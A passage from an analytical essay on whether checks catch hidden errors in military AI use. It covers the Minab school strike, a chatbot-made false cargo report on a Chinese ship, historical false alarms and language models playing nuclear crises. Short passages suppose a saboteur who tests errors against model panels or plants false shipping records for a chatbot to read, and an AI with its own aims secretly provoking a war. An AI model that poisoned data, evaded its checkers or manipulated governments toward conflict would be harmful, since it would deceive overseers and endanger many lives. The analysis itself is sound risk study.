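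If an organization managed to lower the correlation, the benefit could be considerable. In Kohli's formula, reducing it from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise nine judges from 2.2 effective votes to about 3.5. Similarly, Goel and colleagues found that in training, a stronger model learned more from a weaker one when the two made different mistakes.

Giving checkers different information may matter more than using different models. In these tests, the models on a panel all answered the same questions, and both members of Skitka's crews watched the same simulator display, so the results leave open whether checkers with separate sources would be much more independent. The officers who caught NORAD's false alarms, for example, had data from sensors that bypassed the faulty equipment. A panel of models that all work from one false report has no separate source to check it against, however varied the models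 are.

Correlated checks are still worth having. In the example at the start of this section, the second checker catches 40% of what the first missed, which lowers the miss rate from 10% to 6%. An organization can also do better than a majority vote by treating any disagreement as a reason to investigate. In the study of Colombian law, for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, even though the majority was often wrong.

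In Kohli's figures, the panel's majority was wrong on about 280 of the 1,000 main sentence pairs, and at least one judge disagreed on about 251 of those. A rule that sent every disagreement to a careful human reviewer would therefore flag roughly 90% of the panel's mistakes. The reviewer would have to check 681 pairs, including about 430 on which the majority was right. That may be practical for a decision that can wait a few days, but much less so in a missile alert. The rule would still miss the 29 unanimous mistakes, and a saboteur who could test attempts against the same models beforehand would look for errors of that kind.

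## The strike on the Minab school

When two checkers disagree, somebody has a reason to look again. In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed that a building in Minab, in southern Iran, no longer matched its official description as a naval facility, and left a note about the changes. The building had become a primary school, and American missiles destroyed it on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US–Israeli war against Iran.

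The attack's planners used AI software, and critics soon asked whether it was to blame. No published account suggests that an AI system or anyone in the US military meant to hit a school, so this is a case of hidden error. It tests whether trained professionals catch such an error before it takes effect.

The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November 2026, and much of the public evidence comes from anonymous officials. Bloomberg published probably the fullest account in September, citing people familiar with the Pentagon's internal review. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026) summarises that account for the Ukrainian outlet Focus, and *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises it for a newsletter strongly opposed to the Trump administration.

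### The attack and the death toll

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, one of Iran's armed forces. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45 a.m., around an hour after the bombing of Iran began, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). But a father told the Post that he got a call at about 11:10 asking parents to collect their children, and that he was waiting outside the school for his two sons when a missile hit it.

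Accounts also differ on the number of missiles. Bloomberg counts two Tomahawk cruise missiles, which hit the school and its grounds. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, counts three and reports that the second hit a prayer room where the principal had moved students after the first. A long enough pause between missiles would have given someone a chance to call off the rest, but the five or ten seconds the father remembered between the first blast and the next two would have been far too short.

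Estimates of the death toll range from just over 150 to 182. Iranian state media reported the highest figure, 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's July CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gives at least 165 civilians. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives 156 civilians, including 120 children, and Bloomberg gives more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students were killed, according to Reuters (2026).

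### A military label on a school

The school building had once been part of the base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence separating it from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was marked out on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Reuters reported in *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* that the school had also run a public website for years.

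None of this changed the building's entry in the main US target database, which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains. Each entry has an agency that is supposed to keep it up to date. One person familiar with the process told the Post that for this building it was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war. The records may show which one was responsible, but if the offices themselves were unsure, each could easily have left the work to the other.

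The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, adds that staff reviewed the building several more times but never updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

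Unlike the people at Natanz and in the cancer clinics, the analyst in 2019 understood the anomaly correctly, as the argument assumes people will. But the information never reached anyone choosing targets.

The age of the satellite images may matter less than it seems. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that they were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. According to Erfan, an image from 2018 already showed the painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both reports are right, anyone who checked the old images for signs that the building was no longer military could have found them.

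According to the Times, the neglect arose because the DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, and had never made the Iranian navy a top priority. When the president made it one, entries that few people had needed for years suddenly became urgent.

### The checks before the strike

CENTCOM officers created the coordinates for the strike from the DIA's data, according to the Times. In US procedure, legal advisers review a proposed target and a senior commander, usually of three-star rank, approves it. According to Just Security, the process probably failed during target development, when officers must confirm that a target is lawful and the information about it is current.

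At least one safeguard worked as designed. The databases carried warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the warnings came from the Pentagon's platform for developing targets and called for staff to verify the old intelligence again. Cohen's sources say senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school.

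It is unclear how many targets had such a warning. If only a few did, ignoring it is very hard to excuse. If hundreds did, commanders could not have used the warning to pick out the school, and they had to choose between delaying part of the attack and going ahead.

A separate step, called target vetting, checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but commanders don't have to order it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. CENTCOM did review its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started vetting.

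Reviewers normally check targets once more in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a report for the news site Semafor, that a reviewer who notices an anomaly can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. But a reviewer who has only the old information has little reason to suspect an anomaly or request the comparison that would reveal it.

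The legal review had the same weakness. Just Security points out that a lawyer who started from the DIA's label would not have found the error. An officer estimating civilian deaths would probably have expected few, because the building was labeled military. Since both relied on the same label, they were close to a single check, and a second lawyer would have added almost nothing. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded within two weeks that the United States had not taken all feasible precautions.

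The staff most likely to raise questions that other reviewers didn't were mostly gone by the time of the strike. The Pentagon adopted a plan for reducing civilian harm in 2022 and later hired about 166 people to carry it out, according to the Lawfare analysis *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026). Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had since cut such staff by about 90%. CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site.

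Civilian-harm staff look for people who might be near a target, so they might have noticed the school's website even if the database entry looked valid. Ten people would still have struggled to check a thousand targets, but they could have concentrated on sites in towns, which would have included the school in Minab.

### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System, a planning platform made by Palantir, combines data from more than 150 sources, according to Калинин. Officers can plan a strike in this one program by clicking and dragging, and Albergotti writes that this condenses hours or days of work into minutes. Anthropic's model Claude scans and summarises documents for the platform. According to the Times, Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest.

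Reports differ on how large a role Maven played in choosing the targets. The Post writes that Maven suggested targets for the Iran campaign, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. Albergotti's sources say the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and that the Minab base was probably on a list CENTCOM had built over decades. Both accounts could be true if Maven took some of its suggestions from such lists.

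US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which is one every 86 seconds. That figure is easy to mistake for the time an officer had to examine each target. In fact many teams worked in parallel. If they had reviewed all 1,000 targets on the day itself, the average time for each would have depended on the number of teams:

| Teams working around the clock | Average time per target |
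|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 29 minutes |
| 50 | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes |

The real number of teams is not public. The table also leaves out the time before the war, when staff prepared much of the list. If a careful check takes an analyst three hours, checking 1,000 targets would take 3,000 hours, which 25 analysts could finish in ten 12-hour days. The Times reports that the DIA and the agency that handles satellite imagery have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at commands like CENTCOM.

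The pace of the first day does not explain the failure very well, because the school was in a fixed place and its entry had been wrong for about a decade. In a July letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators similarly object that commanders cited expediency even though the administration had spent weeks planning the war. But planners added hundreds of targets in the last weeks, and it is unclear whether the school was among them.

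According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg, the order for an extensive assault came in the final days of February, and staff had far less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. But the government largely chose that deadline itself. Planners could have left the buildings with the oldest entries until later in the campaign, though they would have lost some surprise.

The pace slowed afterwards. CENTCOM had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March and about 13,000 after a month, an average of about 430 a day. That pace still worried Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment. He told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review intelligence and that mistakes will follow.

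### The dispute over AI's part

CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Humans apparently made the final decision at Minab, which is why several observers think blaming AI for the strike is a mistake.

Officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which probably reflected a common human mistake in wartime. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs, and Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. A simple internet search could have found the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

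Crootof thinks the important question is how the Pentagon makes targeting decisions, whatever tools it uses. She blames a flawed process and the decision to scrap the safeguards against civilian harm. She thinks AI can still do harm, because a fast system given bad data produces bad results faster. She also doubts that keeping a person in the process solves the problem, because people tend to defer to machines, as the students in Skitka's flight simulator did.

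Bloomberg's September account gave AI a larger role than Albergotti had in March or Crootof in April. It listed over-reliance on AI as a cause of the strike, alongside outdated intelligence and staff cuts. Some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to identify old or contradictory intelligence by itself, and it did not. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon "blames AI" for the strike goes beyond this finding, because over-reliance is a mistake by the people using a system and was one of three causes.

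Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. Palantir did not put the wrong label in the database. But if CENTCOM's staff thought Maven was checking the data, and Palantir thought that was the staff's job, then nobody was checking it.

Semafor's sources and Bloomberg's can both be right, because people made the original error and may then have trusted software to catch it. It is harder to tell whether anyone skipped a check because they trusted Maven. Expecting Maven to find problems does not prove that anyone did, and Cohen's sources instead attribute skipped checks to commanders being in a hurry.

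The two accounts are also hard to reconcile, because warnings about old data did appear somewhere. They may have appeared in the targeting databases but not in Maven, or senior commanders may have seen them while the staff relying on Maven did not. The unreleased review might settle this.

The same kind of error has happened without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and the resulting bombing killed three people. According to the Times, military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

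An older case shows how hard it is to separate human error from machine error. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. O'Connor writes that investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. Crootof calls automation bias a primary cause, because the ship's combat system marked the airliner with the symbol for a fighter jet and the crew trusted the symbol despite contrary data. These explanations hardly conflict, since trusting a wrong display is also a human error.

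On the evidence so far, the old label was the main cause of the Minab strike and AI's contribution was probably indirect. Maven helped CENTCOM attack a very large number of places at once. It may also have made an old entry look freshly analysed. Just Security raises this possibility when it writes of a "false aura of analytical confidence", but nobody has published direct evidence that it happened.

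### Changes to Maven

After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify the target, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Erfan, whose newsletter reports the change, sees it as repairing the gap that contributed to the strike. Palantir evidently thinks software can do some of the checking that CENTCOM's staff had expected, but adding the features isn't an admission of fault, because a company may add a safeguard after any accident.

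Whether the new features would have saved the school depends on which sources they use. A program that only rereads the target database would find no inconsistency in the entry. To catch the error, it would need newer images, the analyst's note or public information. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing the database with services such as Google Maps and having people review any mismatch. That would provide a separate source of information, like the direct sensor feeds that exposed NORAD's false alarms.

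The new features could also make staff less careful. People who expected Maven to catch old data when it couldn't will presumably trust it more now that it can. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. He also said that armed forces rarely ask for civilian-protection features in AI tools, so they don't get them.

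### An unreleased report

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg. Within a week, the first two stages of a standard damage assessment indicated the same, and evidence was emerging that old intelligence was partly to blame. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran on 7 March and suggested two days later that Iran might have Tomahawks, though it has none. On 11 March the Times published the preliminary findings of the military's investigation.

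The military was much slower to study the strike in depth. In the third stage of an assessment, analysts normally examine all the available intelligence, but by early July nobody had ordered that stage. One of Cohen's sources said that leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of the previous year, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The agency's director later lost his job. A US official, however, told Cohen that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage. If the first explanation is right, the case clearly shows the fear of bringing bad news that Landau and Chisholm described.

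The independent investigator submitted findings in April, and CENTCOM held on to them. It also let only a handful of officers see what the people involved in the strike had said in interviews, although sharing the interviews more widely might have helped commanders who were still bombing Iran avoid similar mistakes. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be released until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) repeats this and adds that the report had been nearly finished for months. O'Connor found it still unreleased on 26 November.

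The first diagnosis took days, compared with years for Stuxnet, which supports the sceptic. It came too late for the people in the school but could have protected others, since more strikes on old targets followed. The Post reported in March that the military was bringing in more analysts to vet targets, so some correction may have happened despite the secrecy.

### From one strike to larger harm

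A sceptic can also point out that one wrong target among more than a thousand is a low error rate. It may not be the true rate, because nobody has published a count of the other wrong entries, and commanders bypassed the warnings for other strikes too. The expected number of such mistakes is

wrong strikes = targets × share with a wrong label × share of wrong labels that the checks miss.

Suppose, for illustration, that one label in 500 is wrong. A command that attacks 100 targets and misses 10% of the wrong labels should expect 0.02 wrong strikes. If software lets it attack 1,000 targets and the hurry raises the miss rate to 50%, it should expect one wrong strike. Attacking ten times as many targets would then produce fifty times as many expected mistakes, even if the software made no errors.

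Each mistake of this kind still hits only one building, so killing millions of people would take an enormous number of wrong labels, and the pattern would be obvious long before then. A single error could do far more harm by drawing in another major power, so the mistaken report about a ship's cargo in the same war is a better test of escalation.

The Pentagon could have prevented the strike without anyone knowing about the school, by prohibiting attacks on fixed targets that nobody had verified within the past year. The warnings about old data were a weak version of such a rule, since commanders could bypass them. Staff reviewed the building several times after 2019, so even a strict rule might have failed unless it also required reviewers to correct the entry in the target database.

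## The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war as the Minab strike, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report was wrong about its cargo. An analyst had produced the report with the help of an AI chatbot, and officials discovered this only shortly before the operation was due to begin. The chatbot's influence was hidden, but it came from an error, and nothing suggests that the chatbot had an aim of its own. Both sides of the argument can cite the episode, because the military was already preparing to act on the mistake when somebody caught it.

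Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with the incident.

### From a cargo manifest to aircraft in the air

Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which quotes CNN, describes how an analyst for US special operations forces had intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest and asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted communications from secret government holdings and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

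The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated in the military. The familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like any other intelligence product (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*).

Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Military aircraft took off and an armed team got ready to board. Officials then looked more closely at the report and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

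| Chance to catch the error | What happened |
|---|---|
| The analyst reads the chatbot's answer | The analyst accepts it |
| The analyst turns it into a formal report | AI does the formatting, and the error stays in |
| The report goes out to the military | Nobody stops it; it is unclear whether a second person reviewed it |
| Commanders decide whether to act | They plan an interception |
| Aircrews and a boarding team prepare | Preparations go ahead |
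| Officials take a closer look just before the operation | They find the error and stop |

The five failed checks that a sceptic might count against the one success were hardly independent. A pilot cannot check a cargo manifest. The commanders could have asked where the claim came from, but if they had only the finished report, they were relying on the same chatbot answer as the analyst. More checks of the same kind would probably have missed the error too, so the officials who caught it probably looked at something the others had not, such as the original intelligence.

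The chatbot may also have hidden whether its sources agreed. An intelligence officer normally treats agreement between public records and intercepted messages as corroboration. A system that merges the two can produce a confident conclusion that neither supports, and a reader of the finished report would find it hard to notice.

*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) calls the episode an apparent textbook example of automation bias. The label fits the analyst fairly well, but not the commanders, who can't have deferred to a machine they didn't know about. Stanislav Petrov, by contrast, knew that his warning came from a satellite system he distrusted. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their data. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident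 and harder to see where the data came from.

The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable, but Schuler reports that each organization chooses its own systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. Requiring every report to state which parts came from a chatbot would take little effort. It might not be enough, since students in Skitka's study followed wrong instructions about as often when the word "Verify" appeared beside them as when it didn't. A stronger rule would require a second analyst to reach the same conclusion from the original intelligence, without seeing the chatbot's answer, before anyone planned an armed operation.

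### What is known and what is not

Everything public about the episode comes from CNN's anonymous sources, and some details have fewer sources than others. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the relevant paragraphs. All four sources described plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and one other source said aircraft were in the air. Only one person said the report "almost started a war".

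The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with finding the error, but in CNN's original story the analyst wrote the report and other officials found the problem. Many headlines also imply that the chatbot invented the cargo. CNN wrote that it "inaccurately identified" the material, which could equally mean that it misread an ambiguous entry. Much industrial equipment has both civilian and nuclear uses, so a person might have made the same mistake.

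CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that the ship's destination is unknown and that US Central Command did not immediately respond to questions. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Keating notes that CNN's account does not explain how officials discovered the error.

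That last gap matters most for the argument. If procedure required a fresh review of the evidence before any boarding, the system worked as designed and would probably catch the next mistake too. Catching this one was closer to luck if an officer just happened to become suspicious.

IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have called for inspectors general to investigate both this episode and the Minab strike, and to find out whether the military has failed to disclose other serious AI failures. The Maritime Executive writes that CNN's sources knew of comparable earlier errors. Nobody would have a record of errors that no one caught, which limits what a sceptic can conclude from the fact that people evidently caught the earlier ones too.

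### How close it came to war

The evidence that US forces nearly boarded the ship is much stronger than the evidence that this nearly led to war. War would also have depended on how Chinese leaders responded to a boarding, and how American leaders then responded to them.

A very similar mistake happened without AI in 1993. US intelligence concluded that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship bound for the Persian Gulf, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed the ship, which spent weeks at sea without a port to unload in. Inspectors then searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none of the chemicals. China demanded an apology, the United States refused, and the dispute went no further.

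China and the United States have also avoided war after incidents in which people died. The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 led to angry protests but no fighting. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, killing the Chinese pilot. China held the American crew for eleven days before releasing them.

These cases support the sceptic, because friction exists on both sides of a confrontation. But an armed boarding during a war would have been riskier than the inspection of the *Yinhe*, which took place in port with China's consent. If sailors had resisted and someone had fired, each government would have had to judge within hours whether the other had intended the violence. The Maritime Executive seems about right that a boarding would almost certainly cause a significant diplomatic incident, but would lead to a broader conflict only in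 the wrong circumstances.

### Starting a war and tilting a crisis

The chatbot's contribution was small compared with what people had already done. The US government had gone to war with Iran and sent ships, aircraft and boarding teams to the region. Its officers were looking for nuclear shipments, and they were used to acting quickly on intelligence. The report nearly led to an armed operation, though in peacetime it might have led to a diplomatic inquiry instead.

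Critics of the friction argument have this kind of marginal influence in mind, but the ship case only partly fits. The war with Iran was under way, but the United States and China were not close to fighting each other. The false report would have come closer to the start of any path to war between them, and many more decisions would have had to go wrong before a war began.

How much difference a push makes depends on how undecided the leaders are. Suppose, for illustration, that a convincing false report triples the odds that a government will attack:

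| Chance of attack without the report | Chance with it | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 25% | 15 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 |
| 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 |

The false report is most dangerous in a crisis when leaders are undecided about attacking. It adds little risk in calm times, when they are very unlikely to attack, or when they have nearly decided to attack already. A saboteur who could choose the moment would therefore wait for a crisis in which leaders were undecided. Errors aren't timed deliberately, but they may also be more common in a crisis, because staff are hurried and more reports arrive.

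### Whether wars happen by accident

Some historians doubt that a mistake can start a war. Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that no wars are accidental, because leaders choose to fight even if they don't intend a long war or a defeat.

Marc Trachtenberg takes a similar view in his 2000 paper "The 'Accidental War' Question". He has argued that the leaders of 1914 understood that general mobilization would mean war, and that those who ordered it accepted the consequence. The First World War is the usual example of an accidental war, in which mobilization plans and railway timetables supposedly forced governments into a conflict they did not want. If Trachtenberg is right, it is hard to name any war that began by accident.

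This considerably strengthens the sceptic's case. If Blainey and Trachtenberg are right, a failing chip or a wrong cargo report can lead to war only if leaders decide to fight, and leaders usually know how terrible a war would be and have reasons to avoid it. The nuclear false alarms fit this view, since nobody launched a weapon in response.

But a leader can deliberately choose war because of something false. Blainey's own theory allows for this, since he thought wars usually begin when two governments disagree about which is stronger, so at least one must be wrong. A hidden influence that made a government overconfident would therefore act on what he considered the main cause of war.

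In a recent example, the CIA judged in 2002 that aluminium tubes ordered by Iraq were meant for uranium centrifuges. Specialists at the US Department of Energy thought they were for artillery rockets, and investigators agreed with the specialists after the 2003 invasion. The tubes were an important part of the public case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The invasion was deliberate, but the misidentified cargo helped to justify it.

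So the historians' claim and the critics' reply are compatible, because the historians describe how leaders make a decision and the critics worry about what those leaders believe. This is a problem for the friction argument. Once a leader has decided on war, the officers and technicians below usually check that the order is genuine, but few can check whether the reason for it is true. Having many of them therefore adds less protection against a false report than against a rogue officer or an unauthorized command.

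### The Gulf of Tonkin, August 1964

The Gulf of Tonkin incident is probably the best-documented case of a government using force after an attack that never happened. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, reconstructed the incident in a classified study that the agency released in 2005.

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* off the coast of North Vietnam. This attack was real, although only one bullet hit the ship. President Lyndon Johnson did not retaliate, but he sent a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, to join the patrol.

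On 4 August, American listeners intercepted North Vietnamese messages and warned the ships that another attack might be coming. According to Hanyok, the listeners had misread the messages, and North Vietnam's navy was busy that night salvaging boats damaged two days earlier. Now expecting an attack, the crews reported radar contacts and torpedoes in the dark and fired at them for hours.

The patrol's commander, Captain John Herrick, soon had doubts. In the early afternoon, Washington time, he reported that freak weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the contacts, and that the crew of the *Maddox* had made no visual sightings. He advised a "complete evaluation before any further action". Herrick was the person best placed to check the reported contacts, and he did so nearly ten hours before Johnson announced air strikes on television.

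Officials in Washington looked for more evidence. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the military chiefs put together five reasons for believing in the attack. Two came from intercepted messages. A third was the judgement of Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, who had been partly persuaded by one of those intercepts. In that message, North Vietnam seemed to admit losing two boats in the battle. Hanyok concluded that NSA analysts had combined separate messages, that the original probably mentioned two lost "comrades", and that it concerned the fighting of 2 August.

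The same source had therefore led the crews to expect an attack, appeared to confirm their reports, and convinced the admiral whose opinion counted as further confirmation. McNamara had enough time, and his staff did check the reports, but their checks depended on that same source.

Hanyok also found that the NSA withheld most of the contrary evidence. The main reports to the administration left out about 90% of the relevant intercepts, and the ones they included supported the story of an attack. He did not think anyone had done this on political orders. In his account, analysts made honest mistakes, and people at the agency then covered them up to protect themselves.

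How much the error mattered depends on what Johnson's government would have done without it. Officials had already listed bombing targets in North Vietnam and, months earlier, drafted a congressional resolution authorizing force. The United States was also supporting secret raids on the North Vietnamese coast, which may have provoked the real attack on 2 August. Sustained bombing did not begin until March 1965, after an attack on American forces at Pleiku in South Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, compared such incidents to streetcars, meaning another would always come along.

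On the other hand, Johnson had not retaliated for the first attack, and he was campaigning for election as the more cautious candidate. The supposed second attack led him to retaliate. Congress passed the resolution on 7 August with only two votes against, and Johnson used it as his authority for a war that killed more than 58,000 Americans and, by most estimates, well over a million Vietnamese.

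The false report probably brought the first air strikes forward and made the later war easier to start, but it probably did not decide whether there would be a war. A similar incident in September 1964 suggests how much the result depended on Johnson's mood. Two other destroyers reported a night attack in the same waters, again on the basis of radar contacts, but this time Johnson was sceptical and did not retaliate.

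### A third party that wants a war

In the early 1960s, strategists such as Herman Kahn worried about *catalytic war*, in which a third party provokes two states into fighting each other with their own weapons and armies. For example, a smaller country might secretly fire a missile at one superpower, hoping that the target would blame the other superpower.

The idea seemed far-fetched even then, because the third party would have to hide its role completely and would risk being drawn into the war. James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argued in a 2021 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* that AI makes it more plausible. A terrorist group or a small state might be able to fake a video of a leader, flood social media during a crisis or corrupt the data behind a warning system, none of which requires a missile. AI-supported systems that speed up decisions would also leave the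 targets of the deception less time to find out who was responsible.

A hoax in November 2008 came close to this with an ordinary phone call. Gunmen from Pakistan had attacked Mumbai, and tensions between India and Pakistan were very high. A caller pretending to be India's foreign minister reached Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. The alarm ended after American diplomats contacted the real foreign minister, who had not made the call. The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* later identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a convicted militant using a mobile phone in his prison cell.

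The caller did not create the crisis, and he needed no accomplices in either army. But his plan failed at the first independent check, when somebody asked the other government directly. Catalytic schemes generally have this weakness, because they depend on two governments not talking to each other, or on neither believing the other.

Someone who wanted trouble between the United States and China could also try to cause a false report like the one about the Chinese ship. The analyst's chatbot drew partly on public information, so a saboteur could plant false shipping records where such a system would find them. There is no published evidence that anyone did this in 2026. The saboteur would have to guess which ship an analyst would ask about, and the false records would have to hold up against classified sources, although planting records for many ships would improve the odds.

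An AI system with its own aims could in principle be the third party, but it would still have to hide its role for as long as the two sides could compare information.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary crises to see whether they push towards war. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a fictional confrontation between the United States and China. The models tested are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

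The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest they differed systematically, in ways that depended on the model. The models' aggressiveness also changed depending on whether the researchers told them to simulate a discussion among the players or just state the team's actions. In the simulated discussions, the players hardly engaged with one another. This is a serious defect for studying organizational checks, because one of the main purposes of a real discussion is to let colleagues object.

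Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate test. He had three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from a list of options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced an intention, which could be a lie.

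| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached at least a strategic nuclear threat | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of a game against itself, so the last column represents one all-out war for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Only Gemini chose all-out war. Payne had added a rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent accidents and unauthorized acts. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the rule turned both into all-out war.

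Those two games illustrate marginal influence. GPT-5.2 had already chosen most of the escalation before accidents added the rest. An accident that moves a player a few steps up the list is survivable near the bottom but disastrous near the top.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline, and in every game with a fixed final turn. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios. But the result is a reason to be careful about asking an AI system for advice near the end of a short decision window.

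The models also misjudged the causes of each other's actions. GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had announced to poor self-control, but Claude was doing it on purpose. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might conceal a real strike, but still predicted nothing worse than a threat. GPT-5.2 chose roughly that, a final nuclear warning, but the accident rule turned it into all-out war. Gemini could not tell that this was an accident.

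None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. Their mildest choice, made 45 times, was to return to the starting position. The lack of concessions may matter more in practice than the rare nuclear wars. Nobody plans to put a language model in charge of a country, but a leader might well ask one for options. If the model's list never includes backing down, the leader sees fewer options than a good human adviser would give. The opioid alert also worked by changing what appeared on a menu.

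These games are poor evidence about whether an AI system could cause a real war. Each model played a lone leader, with no advisers to persuade, no allies to consult and no officers who could question an order. Payne's accident rule could only make an attack larger, whereas real friction can also make a missile fail or give a crew a reason to wait. Every game also ended with a winner, and the losing model suffered no real destruction.

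The simulations therefore test the advice but not the organization that receives it. A better experiment would put the model on a human team with other advisers and independent intelligence sources, and measure how often the team's decision changed. It could also give one adviser a false cargo report and count how many people asked for the source.

### How small pushes add up

An effect too small to notice in one crisis can matter over many. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI-written intelligence adds one percentage point to the risk of war in each of 20 crises. Each time, there is a 99% chance that it doesn't cause a war, so the chance that it causes none in all 20 is 0.99^20, or about 82%. That leaves about an 18% chance of at least one war that would not otherwise have happened.

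| Added risk per crisis | 5 crises | 20 crises | 50 crises |
|---|---|---|---|
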